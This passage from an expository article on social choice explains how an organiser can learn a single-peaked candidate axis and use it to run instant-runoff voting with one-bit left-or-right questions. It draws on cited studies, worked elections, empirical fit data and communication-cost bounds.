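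The algorithm takes O(nm) time because it runs for at most m rounds and checks a few candidates per voter in each. Reading n rankings of m candidates takes about as long, so no method can be much faster. An earlier matrix-based method by Bartholdi and Trick (1986) takes O(nm²). Escoffier and colleagues concede that the difference hardly matters in ordinary elections, which have few candidates. Elkind and colleagues base their own linear-time version on two algorithms, one of which was published by Doignon and Falmagne in 1994.

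Testing a proposed axis is simpler than finding one. A ballot fits the axis if, when its candidates are removed from last choice to first, each one is at an end of the remaining axis just before it is removed.

### When several axes fit

Suppose the organiser had sampled only voters 2 and 3. Both rank the Conservatives last, so they have the same top four parties. The organiser could reverse those four on the axis and get a second axis (Pro Patria, Reform, Centre, Social Democrats, Conservatives) that fits both voters just as well.

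A reversal like this is possible whenever all the voters agree on which candidates make up their top two, top three or any larger group short of the whole field, even if they order the group differently. The votes still fit the axis after the reversal because the same candidates lie between any two members of the group, and every voter ranks everyone outside it lower. Kraiczy and Elkind cite Doignon and Falmagne for the converse, that the axis is unique apart from its mirror image if the voters share no such group.

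In an example from Escoffier and colleagues, two voters rank seven candidates, and eight axes fit their rankings. Both voters have the same candidates in their top two and the same candidates in their top three. The organiser can reverse the order of either group, or of the whole axis, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 axes.

Even a large sample of rankings can fit many axes. With m candidates, a single ranking fits 2^(m−1) axes, and Escoffier and colleagues show that if k is a power of two from 2 to 2^(m−1), k different rankings can still fit as many as 2^m/k axes. With ten candidates, for example, 64 different rankings could all fit the same 16 axes.

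The choice between these axes matters as soon as there is another voter. Voter 1 fits the original Estonian axis but not the reversed one. Pro Patria is at the left end of the reversed axis, so if it drops out first, its supporters' votes can only go to Reform under a left-or-right question, even though Voter 1 wants the Conservatives next. An organiser who finds several axes should therefore collect more rankings, or use outside knowledge of the candidates, before choosing one. The algorithm can list all the axes that fit, though there may be exponentially many.

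### How many rankings to sample

Two voters can be enough to identify the axis, if one ranks the candidates from left to right and the other from right to left. But Kraiczy and Elkind show that even 2^(m−2) different rankings, half of all those that fit the axis, may not be enough. This happens when every voter puts the two end candidates in the last two places, because the rankings would still fit if those two candidates swapped ends.

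Random samples do much better. *Generating Single Peaked Votes* (Walsh, 2015) explains how to draw a single-peaked ranking so that each is equally likely. The method tosses a coin to decide whether the leftmost or the rightmost candidate comes last, removes that candidate, and repeats with the rest. Kraiczy and Elkind treat these coin tosses as a random walk, with one step for each removal. After the same number of removals, two voters have the same candidates left exactly when they have removed equally many from the left, which is when their walks meet. The axis is ambiguous only if all the sampled walks meet at the same step.

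They prove that, with some fixed probability, four such walks never meet, however many candidates there are. Sampling batches of four voters therefore soon identifies the axis. O(log 1/δ) rankings are enough to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, and in their experiments five were always enough. *Exact Learning of Preference Structure* (2022), the published version of this work, calls it surprising that the number of rankings needed does not depend on the number of candidates.

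The coin-toss model is unrealistic in giving each end candidate only one in 512 first choices when there are ten candidates. But Kraiczy and Elkind get the same growth rate when every candidate is equally likely to be a voter's peak, and also when the coin is biased.

All these results assume that every voter fits the axis. Testing that assumption takes a much larger sample than finding the axis. If 1% of voters do not fit, a random sample of five will include none of them about 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one such voter, the organiser needs 299 rankings.

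Sometimes the electorate has two axes. Kraiczy and Elkind suggest that some Estonian voters might order the parties from left to right and others by their attitude to the conflict in Ukraine. If half the voters follow each axis and there are more than four candidates, O(m log(m/δ)) rankings are enough to recover both, provided the axes share both end candidates or share neither. The organiser would then know that no single left-or-right question suits everyone.

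Organisers who cannot get full rankings can use simpler data. If each sampled voter compares just one random pair of candidates, O(m³ log(m/δ)) answers identify the axis with high probability in the coin-toss model. Organisers can also use approval ballots, on which voters tick every candidate they find acceptable. *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* looks for an axis on which each voter's ticks form an unbroken stretch. Usually no such axis exists, so the paper compares rules for finding the closest approximation and tests them on French election surveys and the votes of US Supreme Court justices.

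### Asking questions without knowing the axis

Conitzer shows that one voter's full ranking is enough to shorten the questioning of every later voter, even if nobody works out the axis. With m candidates, at most 4m − 6 comparison queries then recover each later voter's full ranking. The first voter's questioning can't be shortened this way, because any single ranking fits some axis.

In one example, six candidates have the true left-to-right order E, C, B, F, A, D, which the organiser does not know. The organiser knows that one voter's ranking is A ≻ D ≻ F ≻ B ≻ C ≻ E and is now questioning a second voter.

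1. The organiser finds the new voter's peak by going through the candidates and keeping the best so far. This takes m − 1 queries and gives C.
2. The next task is to find who stands between the two peaks, A and C. A candidate is between them exactly when each voter prefers that candidate to the other voter's peak. The known voter prefers D, F and B to C, so the organiser asks the new voter to compare each of them with A. The new voter prefers B and F to A, but not D. The two voters must rank the candidates between their peaks in opposite orders, so the new voter has C ≻ B ≻ F ≻ A. This step takes at most m − 2 queries.
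3. The organiser adds the others in the known voter's order, comparing each with the lowest candidate so far. D loses to A and goes to the bottom. E beats D, which shows that E and D are on opposite sides of C. The organiser then compares E with the candidates below C, starting with B. E wins, so the full ranking is C ≻ E ≻ B ≻ F ≻ A ≻ D.

The last step is short because any candidate added after E must rank below E. Each search down the list starts where the previous one stopped, so the searches take at most m − 1 queries in total. The step also takes at most m − 2 comparisons with the lowest candidate. The four limits add up to 4m − 6.

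The example takes 11 queries, and the limit is 18. If the organiser had known the axis, 7 would have been enough. In Conitzer's experiments, the method took about 3m queries on average.

With twenty candidates, the method guarantees at most 74 queries, but merge sort, a standard sorting method that assumes nothing about the voter, never needs more than 69. The new guarantee is better only with 26 or more candidates. The method also does not give the organiser an axis for left-or-right questions. If every voter has the same ranking, for instance, their answers will never show which of the 2^(m−1) possible axes is the right one.

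### Could votes fit by chance?

If a sample of rankings fits some axis, one might suspect luck. Escoffier and colleagues give a bound that settles the matter for all but the smallest samples. Suppose 18 voters rank five candidates at random and independently of one another. A given axis allows 16 of the 120 possible rankings, so all 18 voters fit it with probability (16/120)^18. There are 120 possible axes, so the probability that at least one of them fits everybody is at most

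$$120\times\left(\frac{16}{120}\right)^{18}\approx 2\times10^{-14},$$

or about 2 in 100 trillion. Counting each axis and its mirror image once would halve even that. With three candidates the corresponding bound, counting mirror images once, is 3 × (4/6)^18, or about 2 in 1,000.

Real voters read the same news and belong to the same parties, so their rankings are correlated, and Escoffier and colleagues note that such correlations make a fit more likely. The bound shows only that agreement among 18 voters on five candidates needs an explanation other than chance. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* proves that many other restrictions on rankings are just as unlikely to arise at random.

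### How well real votes fit

An exact fit requires every voter to fit the same axis, so one ballot can prevent it. If a million voters rank the candidates ABCD or DCBA and one more ranks them ABDC, then A, C and D are each ranked last by someone, and no axis fits. For a large electorate, a more useful figure is the share of voters who fit the best axis, meaning the one that fits the most voters.

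This share can be high even when voters don't rank the candidates along a common axis. Each ranking fits 2^(m−1) of the m! possible axes, so an axis fits a share 2^(m−1)/m! of the voters on average. The best axis therefore always fits at least 67% of voters with three candidates, 33% with four and 13% with five.

Conitzer (2009) knew of no study of how often real voters' preferences are single-peaked. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, used data from outside politics. They treated sports results, music charts and rankings of cities and universities as elections, with each race, week or criterion as a voter. From these they drew test elections with 30 voters and 15 candidates and measured, among other things, how far each was from single-peaked. Most of the values they measured were large, and they conclude that most algorithms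 designed for small values would probably be of little practical use on this data.

#### Irish ballots

In *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013) measured how well ballots from two constituencies in the 2002 Irish general election fit single-peaked preferences. They used only the ballots on which voters ranked every candidate.

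| | Dublin West | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9 | 12 |
| All ballots | 29,989 | 43,942 |
| Complete rankings | 3,800 | 3,662 |
| Complete rankings that fit the best axis | 109 (2.9%) | 14 (0.4%) |
| Guaranteed minimum | 0.07% | 0.0004% |

Both shares are far above the guaranteed minimum, so the voters' preferences had some structure in common. But an organiser using even the best possible axis would have misdescribed the preferences of at least 97% of these voters.

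Finding the best axis is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, the search took less than three seconds per constituency because it discarded most of the possible axes early.

Only about one in twelve voters in Dublin North ranked all twelve candidates, so those who did may be unusual. In preliminary figures, including incomplete ballots raised the share that fit the axis to 6% in Dublin West and 6.5% in Dublin North. Short ballots fit more easily because they contain fewer preferences that could contradict the axis. Among complete rankings, Sui and colleagues could raise the share only to 50% in Dublin West and 25% in Dublin North, even with generous allowances for error. If each voter could use whichever of several axes fit, covering all the complete rankings would have required at least 35 axes in Dublin West and 262 in Dublin North.

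Two dimensions worked much better. Sui and colleagues placed each candidate on two axes and required only that a voter prefer X to Y if X lies between the voter's favourite and Y on both axes. This fitted 66% of the complete rankings in Dublin West and 47% in Dublin North. When they also ignored up to two candidates per ballot in Dublin West and three in Dublin North, it fitted more than 99% in both. But this is a weak requirement. Elkind and colleagues prove that, under one version of the definition, every profile with four candidates fits two dimensions. Using two dimensions also doesn't help with left-or-right questions, because a candidate can then have neighbours in many directions.

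These results may not carry over to other elections. Irish constituencies elect several members, so a party may put up more than one candidate, and two candidates from the same party have no obvious order. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) analyses a large collection of ranked ballots from Scotland, Australia and the United States, but it mainly studies who wins rather than how many voters share an axis. An organiser with past ballots from the same kind of election can run the Irish test on them.

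#### Deliberative polls

Surveys with fewer options give higher shares. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues, with samples of 132 to 343 people. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing material and bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussions and questions to experts. Participants answer the same questions before and after.

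| Issue | Options | Guaranteed minimum | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax revenue, New Haven | 4 | 33% | 52% | 80% |
| Electricity policies, Texas (six polls) | 4 | 33% | 37–64% | 50–69% |
| Electricity goals, Texas (one poll) | 4 | 33% | 44% | 58% |
| Electricity goals, Texas (two polls) | 5 | 13% | 24% | 33–36% |
| Airport service, New Haven | 3 | 67% | 77% | 81% |
| Head of state, Australia | 3 | 67% | 83% | 78% |
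| Future of the monarchy, Britain | 3 | 67% | 65% | 65% |

The last two columns give the share of participants who fit the best axis. The British figures fall slightly below the minimum because some participants were indifferent between options, and the minimum applies only when nobody is.

The share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose most for sharing tax revenue, where the options had a natural order from full local control to compulsory sharing. It barely changed on the three issues that had already had a lot of public attention. The average increase was 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and 5 among the rest. Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues, so participants were not simply coming to agree on the answer. List and colleagues conclude that discussion helps people agree on what they disagree about.

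Even the best of these results is discouraging for someone planning to ask left-or-right questions. After a weekend of discussion about four options with a natural order, one participant in five still did not fit the axis, and among the better informed about one in eight did not. These figures also overstate how well the method would work, because the researchers chose each axis after seeing the rankings, while an organiser has to choose one before the vote. Yet all thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussions, including those on which only a quarter of participants had fitted the best axis, so a Condorcet winner is poor evidence of a shared axis.

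On eight of the thirteen issues, the best axis also changed during the discussions. Before the Australian poll, a president elected by the people was in the middle, with a president appointed by parliament on one side and the Queen on the other. Afterwards, the president appointed by parliament was in the middle. The old axis was still the best one for the 227 people the researchers re-interviewed who had not taken part in the discussions, and for the 3,439 Australians in a separate survey after the referendum. An organiser who learned the axis from the participants after their discussions would have had the wrong one for everybody else.

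## Running the elimination with left-or-right questions

Once an organiser has chosen an axis, running the vote takes only a small change to the progressive protocol. Conitzer and Sandholm described that protocol in 2005 for voters who may rank the candidates in any order. It works as follows:

1. Make every candidate active and ask every voter for a first choice. This is the voter's current choice.
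2. Count how many voters currently choose each active candidate.
3. If one candidate has more than n/2 votes, declare that candidate the winner and stop.
4. Otherwise, eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes, breaking any tie by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Ask each of that candidate's supporters which active candidate they like best, and make the answer their current choice.
6. Go back to step 2.

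De Panafieu and colleagues added step 3 to make the protocol more practical. Voters whose current choice survives a round need no new question, because eliminating another candidate doesn't change which one they like best.

When all voters fit a known axis, de Panafieu and colleagues replace step 5 with one that needs less communication. The organiser finds the nearest active candidate on each side of the one just eliminated. If both sides have one, each supporter of the eliminated candidate answers "left" or "right". If one side is empty, all the votes go to the candidate on the other side without a question. With ten candidates still active, the original step 5 takes four bits per supporter, while the new step takes one bit or none.

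### Why one bit is enough

The new step works only if a supporter's next choice is always either the nearest active candidate on the left or the nearest one on the right. Suppose the organiser is about to eliminate C, and take any voter whose current choice is C.

1. Removing candidates does not reorder the others, so a ranking that never put the middle one of three candidates last still never does. What remains of the voter's ranking is therefore single-peaked on what remains of the axis.
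2. C is at the top of that remaining ranking, so C is its peak. This is true even if the voter's original favourite went out long ago.
3. The top two candidates in a single-peaked ranking are always next to each other. The voter's second choice among the active candidates is therefore C's neighbour on the remaining axis.
4. When C goes out, that neighbour becomes the voter's top choice.

With candidates in the order A, B, C, D, E on the axis, a voter might have the ranking B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A ≻ E. If C is eliminated first and B second, the voter has to choose between A and D, and answers "right". If D is eliminated next, the voter has to choose between A and E, and answers "left". The vote then moves from D back to A, past the former positions of B and C.

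The organiser could not have worked out either answer from the earlier ones. The candidate a voter picks in a left-or-right question becomes their current choice, and they get another question only when that candidate is eliminated, so no voter compares the same two candidates twice. Single-peakedness allows either answer to a question because the two candidates are on opposite sides of the voter's peak.

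The argument depends on the candidates standing on a line. Researchers also study preferences that are single-peaked on a tree, a branching network without loops, where every top segment of a ranking has to form a connected piece of the tree. Elkind and colleagues point out that deleting a candidate from a tree can destroy single-peakedness. Suppose X is connected to A, B and C, who have no other connections, and three voters have the rankings AXBC, BXCA and CXAB. All three rankings fit the tree. X is nobody's first choice, so IRV eliminates X first, leaving the majority cycle ABC, BCA, CAB. If IRV eliminates A next, A's supporter could want either B or C, and more branches would mean more possibilities. On a line, a candidate has at most two neighbours, who become neighbours of each other when the candidate is eliminated.

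#### Questions nobody needs to answer

A candidate at the end of the active axis has only one neighbour, so the organiser knows where their votes will go without asking their supporters a question. If the rightmost candidate is eliminated, the next one along becomes the new end, and that candidate's supporters will not need a question either.

When two candidates are left, the organiser does not have to transfer any more votes, because either one candidate has a majority or they are tied and the tie-breaking rule decides. The last possible question therefore comes when three candidates are left and the middle one is eliminated, so an election with m candidates has at most m − 2 rounds of left-or-right questions.

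### An election with eighteen voters

De Panafieu and colleagues illustrate the protocol with 18 voters and five candidates, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right.

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At first, the organiser sees only the first column. A candidate needs a majority to win, which is at least 10 of the 18 votes.

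| Count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Result | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 goes out | 2 left |
| Second | 6 | | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 goes out | None needed |
| Third | 6 | | 5 | 7 | | 2 goes out | 2 left, 3 right |
| Fourth | 8 | | | 10 | | 3 wins | |

Candidate 1's two supporters both answer "left", so their votes go to candidate 0. Candidate 4 is at the right-hand end, so its three votes go to candidate 3 without a question. When candidate 2 is eliminated, "left" means candidate 0, because candidate 1 has already been eliminated. Two of candidate 2's supporters answer "left" and three answer "right", so candidate 3 wins by 10 to 8.

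The 18 first choices take three bits each, or 54 bits. The two rounds of questions add 2 and 5, for a total of 61. Without knowing the axis, the organiser would have needed 15 bits for the later choices instead of 7: four for two choices among four candidates, six for the choices of candidate 4's supporters, and five for those of candidate 2's supporters.

The answers from candidate 1's two supporters decided the election. If either had answered "right", candidate 0 would have had at most 5 votes in the third count and candidate 2 at least 6. Candidate 0 would then have been eliminated, all of 0's votes would have moved to 2, and 2 would have beaten 3 by 11 to 7.

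### Finding a first choice by halving the axis

First choices account for 54 of the 61 bits. Voters usually give them by picking a name from a list, but an organiser who knows the axis can also find a voter's peak by asking the voter to compare candidates. Conitzer uses a binary search, in which each comparison halves the number of possible peaks.

1. Take the stretch of the axis that might contain the peak. At first this is the whole axis.
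2. Ask the voter to compare the candidate in the middle of the stretch with that candidate's right-hand neighbour.
3. If the voter prefers the middle candidate, discard everyone to the right of that candidate. If the voter prefers the neighbour, discard the middle candidate and everyone to the left.
4. Repeat until one candidate is left.

Step 3 is valid because preferences are single-peaked. If the voter's peak were the right-hand neighbour or anyone beyond, the neighbour would be nearer to the peak than the middle candidate is, so the voter would prefer the neighbour. The same reasoning works in the other direction.

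With candidates 0 to 4, the organiser first asks every voter to compare 2 and 3. Voters who prefer 3 then compare 3 and 4, which identifies their peak. Voters who prefer 2 then compare 1 and 2. If they prefer 2 again, 2 is their peak, and if they prefer 1, they also compare 0 and 1. A voter whose peak is 0 or 1 therefore answers three questions, and everyone else answers two. In the election above, the first choices take 6 × 3 + 12 × 2 = 42 bits, which lowers the total from 61 to 49.

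The search takes at most ⌈log m⌉ comparisons, or five for twenty candidates and ten for a thousand, compared with m − 1 without an axis.

However, a voter who already has a favourite among twenty candidates can name that person immediately, so five comparisons would be unnecessary. The comparisons are also between neighbours, who may be hard to tell apart. Binary search also relies on the axis from the first question, whereas a voter who names a favourite gives a correct first choice even if the rest of their ranking doesn't fit that axis. Binary search makes more sense for something like a budget with a thousand possible amounts, where people may have no exact figure in mind but can say whether they would go higher.

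### Wording, ties and missing replies

The organiser can name the candidates instead of using the words "left" and "right". When 2 goes out in the example, the question can be "Candidate 2 is out. Do you prefer candidate 0 or candidate 3?" The answer is still one bit, and the organiser's software can translate it into "left" or "right". Naming the candidates is better because a voter who remembers the original axis might think "left" means 1, who has already gone out. The voter also does not need to know the axis or agree with it, and in a political election nobody has to accept a "left" or "right" label.

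The organiser has to fix the tie-breaking rule before the vote. Otherwise, whoever breaks a tie for last place will already know the scores and may be able to choose the winner. De Panafieu and colleagues always keep the candidate with the smaller number, which is convenient in proofs. But when candidates are numbered from left to right, this rule favours the candidate farther to the left in every tie. An organiser can avoid this bias by drawing lots before the vote to set a separate order for breaking ties.

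The tie-breaking rule should also use only information that the protocol collects anyway. Eliminating the tied candidate who had fewer first choices at the start requires no extra questions, but eliminating the one with fewer second choices would require asking every voter for a second choice. De Panafieu and colleagues note that rules of this kind can increase the worst-case amount of communication.

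Some theorists follow every possible way of breaking each tie and report all the candidates who could win, rather than choosing a tie-breaking rule. Finding the winners under this "parallel universes" version of IRV is NP-hard, although de Panafieu and colleagues say it is manageable in practice. The method would be awkward in a live vote, because the organiser would have to question the supporters of each tied candidate about eliminations that might never happen.

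#### Voters who do not reply

The protocol is guaranteed to find the true IRV winner only if everyone answers. In the example, candidate 3 wins because three of candidate 2's supporters answer "right". If two of them fail to reply, the last count is tied 8 to 8. If all three fail to reply, candidate 0 wins 8 to 7.

The simplest policy is to give voters a deadline and set aside the votes of those who miss it. The winner then needs more than half of the votes still in the count. This is safe as long as votes that are set aside never return, because the leader keeps all their votes and the total can only fall. If late voters can rejoin, the threshold needs to stay at half of all n voters, or a candidate might win with a majority that later replies would have overturned.

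The axis helps a little with missing replies, because votes for an end candidate can be transferred correctly without asking the voter. For everyone else, the organiser could collect a full ranking at the start and use it only if the voter misses a question. Guessing "left" or "right" from other supporters' answers would be a mistake, since single-peakedness allows a candidate's supporters to split in any proportion.

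### When to stop asking

Stopping at a strict majority never gives the wrong winner, but the organiser can sometimes stop sooner. In the example's last round of questions, candidate 3 already had 7 votes and needed 10. If the three voters who answered "right" had replied first, the organiser could have ended the vote without waiting for the other two.

The organiser can also sometimes eliminate the next candidate before every voter has answered, because only the two neighbours of an eliminated candidate can gain votes. When candidate 1 was eliminated, the two outstanding votes could go only to 0 or 2. Candidate 4, with 3 votes, was certain to be last whatever those two voters answered, so the organiser could have eliminated 4 immediately. The elimination after that had to wait, because their answers determined whether 0 or 2 would go out.

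Ideally, the organiser would stop as soon as the remaining answers could not change the winner, but checking for this can be very hard. Walsh (2008), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, proved that for IRV with weighted votes and three or more candidates, deciding whether the winner is already settled is coNP-complete, even if all the votes have to fit a known axis. A vote of weight 5 counts as five identical votes. Shareholder meetings and some elected assemblies use such weights.

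A yes-or-no problem is in coNP if every "no" answer can be verified quickly with the right evidence. Here, the evidence that the winner is not settled is two ways of filling in the missing preferences, each electing a different candidate. A coNP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in coNP, and no known method solves one quickly in every case.

Walsh's proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum, which is already known to be hard. The proof turns any such list into an unfinished election on the axis A, B, C. If the numbers add up to 2k, the votes are as follows.

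| Ranking | Weight | Weight for the list 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| B ≻ C ≻ A | 6k − 1 | 17 |
| A ≻ B ≻ C | 4k | 12 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | 4k | 12 |
| Not yet known | Twice each number | 2, 4 and 6 |

The list 1, 2, 3 splits evenly into 3 and 1 + 2. If the missing vote of weight 6 goes to A and the other two go to C, then A and C have 18 each and B has 17. B is eliminated, B's votes move to C, and C wins by 35 to 18.

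B wins with any other division of the missing votes. B has at least 17 votes, so B can come last only if A and C each have at least 18, which requires the 12 missing votes to split evenly between them. Otherwise, B reaches the final against A or C and gets at least 29 of the 53 votes, because the voters on the far side of B always prefer B to the other finalist.

So C can still win exactly when the numbers can be split evenly. If the list were 1, 1, 4 instead, the missing weights would be 2, 2 and 8. No group of these adds up to 6, so B has already won. Any fast way to check whether such an election is over could also be used to check whether a list of numbers can be split evenly, however long the list and however large the numbers.

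The theorem matters less when all votes count equally and there are few candidates. Walsh notes that the organiser can then try every combination of missing votes, since only the number of voters with each ranking matters. With three candidates on an axis and 100 missing voters, there are 176,851 combinations, which a computer can check easily. But this approach quickly becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows. With five candidates and the same number of missing voters, there are more than a billion billion combinations.

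Walsh's construction also relies on voters who have not given a first choice, but the progressive protocol collects all first choices before it eliminates anyone. With three candidates, the check is then easy, even when votes are weighted. Only the middle candidate's supporters can still have a question to answer, so the organiser can compare the result if they all go left with the result if they all go right. If the same candidate wins both ways, the election is over.

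Conitzer and Sandholm had already shown in *Vote Elicitation* that, for unrestricted rankings, this check is hard with equally weighted votes and many candidates, even when only one ballot is missing. The difficulty comes from the eliminations. Walsh shows that an axis makes the check easy under a knockout tournament of head-to-head votes, because the Condorcet winner always wins and the organiser only needs enough preferences to identify that candidate. An axis doesn't help in this way under IRV, which may eliminate the Condorcet winner.

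### Keeping voters within reach

Voters have to stay online until the count ends or come back when the organiser contacts them, for example by email. De Panafieu and colleagues think this is unrealistic for large political elections but may be reasonable for small or low-stakes votes. They recommend building the progressive protocol into interactive voting platforms.

The wait can be long even if each voter answers few questions. An election with 20 candidates may need 18 rounds after the first. These might take a few minutes in a meeting, but could take almost three weeks if voters have a day to answer each email. The organiser can shorten the process by eliminating several candidates together when their combined votes are fewer than those of the next candidate up. None of them could have caught up even with all the others' votes, so the winner stays the same. Each of their supporters then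 answers at most one question, about the nearest candidates who are still active.

A more drastic way to save rounds is to eliminate every candidate whose score is below the average. De Panafieu and colleagues call this IRV-Average and show that a simple adaptation of the progressive protocol can run it. However, IRV-Average is a different voting rule from IRV and may elect a different candidate. Suppose A, B and C stand in that order on the axis and have 6, 4 and 3 votes. The average is 4⅓, so IRV-Average eliminates both B and C, and A wins. IRV eliminates only C, whose votes move to B, and B wins by 7 to 6.

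The organiser's system also has to record each voter's current choice so that it can question the right people. A paper count can transfer anonymous ballots, but a live protocol must be able to contact the person who cast each vote. Voters can use pseudonyms, as long as the system can link their later answers to their first one. The questions also reveal information about other people's votes, which some voters may use to answer strategically.

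Voters who cannot stay can give their whole ranking at the start, through Conitzer's comparison procedure, and then leave. With twenty candidates, this takes up to 23 questions, whereas voters who stay answer at most 5 to find their peak, plus any later left-or-right questions. Both kinds of voter can take part in the same election, because a full ranking contains the answer to any left-or-right question the organiser might need to ask.

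If the candidates have known positions on a scale and voters rank them purely by distance, Conitzer's method needs at most 2⌈log m⌉ comparisons to find a voter's whole ranking, or 10 for twenty candidates. A voter who prefers one candidate to another must be on the preferred candidate's side of the midpoint between the two, so the organiser can run a binary search on the midpoints. In Conitzer's example, five candidates are at 0.02, 0.42, 0.46, 0.78 and 0.92, and the voter is at 0.52. After three comparisons the organiser knows the voter is between 0.47 and 0.60. No midpoint lies inside that interval, so the organiser can work out the whole ranking. This might suit a vote on where to put a bus stop along a road, where people could answer a few questions and leave before the count begins.

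## Counting the bits saved

The election with eighteen voters took 61 bits with left-or-right questions and would have taken 69 if voters had named their later choices. Someone planning a vote doesn't know the profile in advance, so a limit that holds for every profile is more useful than the bit count from one example.

### A ceiling for left-or-right questions

Reporting first choices takes n log₂ m bits, ignoring rounding for now, whatever happens later. The number of further bits depends on how many supporters the eliminated candidates have, because only those voters get a question.

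The weakest candidate can't have many supporters. With j active candidates the average score is n/j, and the lowest score is never above the average. So at most n/j voters answer a question when the number of active candidates falls from j to j − 1. The first such round has m active candidates and the last has three, since two finalists need no further questions. At one bit per answer, de Panafieu and colleagues get a total of at most

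$$n\log m+\frac{n}{m}+\frac{n}{m-1}+\dots+\frac{n}{3}.$$

With sixteen candidates, the fractions 1/16, 1/15, ..., 1/3 add up to 1.88. On average, each voter therefore answers fewer than two left-or-right questions and sends at most 5.9 bits, including the first choice. But a voter whose choice keeps being eliminated could get a question in each of the 14 rounds.

Each fraction 1/j is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between j − 1 and j, so the sum of the fractions is smaller than the area from 2 to m, which is ln(m/2). Since ln m is a constant multiple of log m, the total communication is O(n log m) bits. With a thousand candidates, each voter answers fewer than six later questions on average.

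### The same count when voters name candidates

Without an axis, the eliminated candidate's supporters have to name one of the candidates still active. If k candidates remain, that takes log k bits, and at most n/(k + 1) voters have to do it. The ceiling becomes

$$n\left(\log m+\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\frac{\log k}{k+1}\right).$$

The term for k = 1 is zero, because nobody needs to name the only candidate left. Each answer takes less than log m bits, and there are fewer than n ln m answers, so the total is O(n(log m)²), the bound that Conitzer and Sandholm found in 2005. An election in which every possible ranking occurs equally often reaches the ceiling, because all the active candidates are tied in every round and each elimination therefore affects as many voters as possible.

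For sixteen candidates this comes to 8.5 bits per voter. The limit is still 1.88 later answers per voter, but those answers now average 2.4 bits instead of one. The difference is greatest at the start, when naming one of the fifteen remaining candidates takes 3.9 bits. By the last question only two candidates remain, so the answer takes one bit with or without an axis.

The axis therefore makes later answers shorter but only slightly rarer. They become rarer because votes on a line can move only to neighbours and so can't keep every candidate tied. With 36 voters, four candidates and no axis, the first elimination can affect 9 voters and the second 12, for 21 later answers. With single-peaked preferences, the maximum is 20. This can happen when A, B, C and D start with 8, 8, 8 and 12 votes. If B loses the tie for last place and B's supporters split evenly between A and C, the three remaining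 candidates have 12 votes each, and C can then lose the next tie. The gap may be wider with more candidates.

### What the axis is worth

The table compares the bits per voter used by the progressive protocol and by collecting whole rankings. The two rows for the progressive protocol are upper bounds.

| What voters send | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any full ranking | 4.6 | 44.3 | 296.0 |
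| A full single-peaked ranking | 3 | 15 | 63 |
| First choice, then names as needed | 2.7 | 8.5 | 17.3 |
| First choice, then left or right as needed | 2.6 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| First choice only | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Most of the saving in a live vote comes from asking voters only when an answer is needed. With sixteen candidates, this alone reduces the number of bits from 44.3 to 8.5, and knowing the axis saves another 2.6. When everyone submits a whole ranking at once, knowing the axis saves 29.3 bits. Knowing the axis therefore helps an organiser only a little if voters can stay online, but a lot if they must submit everything in a single ballot.

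Knowing the axis also puts IRV in a class of voting rules that need less communication. De Panafieu and colleagues place plurality with runoff among the rules that need the least, at Θ(n log m). Under that rule, voters name a first choice, the top two candidates go through, and the other candidates' supporters choose between them. With sixteen candidates, this takes at most 4.9 bits per voter, because at least an eighth of voters chose one of the top two and don't have to answer again. IRV on a known axis takes at most one more bit per voter, although it may eliminate fourteen candidates one at a time.

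### Small elections and whole bits

Real voters can't send a third of a bit, and in small elections the rounding matters. These are the totals for the election with eighteen voters and five candidates:

| What voters send | Total bits |
|---|---|
| Any full ranking | 126 |
| A full single-peaked ranking | 72 |
| First choices, then names as needed | 69 |
| First choices, then left or right as needed | 61 |
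| First choices only | 54 |

Identifying one of 120 rankings takes seven bits, and identifying one of the 16 single-peaked rankings takes four. Each first choice takes three bits. The information in the last row is enough to find the median candidate, candidate 2 here, but not to run IRV, which elects candidate 3.

This profile also needed fewer bits than the worst case. With eighteen voters, the weakest of five candidates has at most 3 supporters, the weakest of four at most 4 and the weakest of three at most 6. Left-or-right questions therefore add at most 13 bits, for a total of 67. If voters named candidates instead, the maximum would be 74 bits, while collecting everyone's full single-peaked ranking takes 72. An organiser who knows the axis and has only five candidates therefore saves no bits in the worst case by running a live vote in which people answer with names instead of collecting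 full rankings.

Even left-or-right questions save few bits when there are few candidates. The next table shows the bits per voter, with the bits for a first choice rounded up to a whole number.

| Candidates | Full single-peaked ranking | Left-or-right questions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 7 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 19 | 7.1 |

With three candidates, a full single-peaked ranking takes fewer bits in the worst case than the live left-or-right protocol. With four or five, it takes at most about half a bit more per voter, and nobody has to come back for another round, so collecting rankings is the better choice for up to five candidates. The live protocol saves nearly three bits per voter at eight candidates and about twelve at twenty, which starts to justify the waiting.

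With five candidates, an ordinary ranked ballot that ignores the axis is also a good option. It takes seven bits instead of four, but most people can rank five names without much trouble, and the count will be right even for voters who don't fit the axis.

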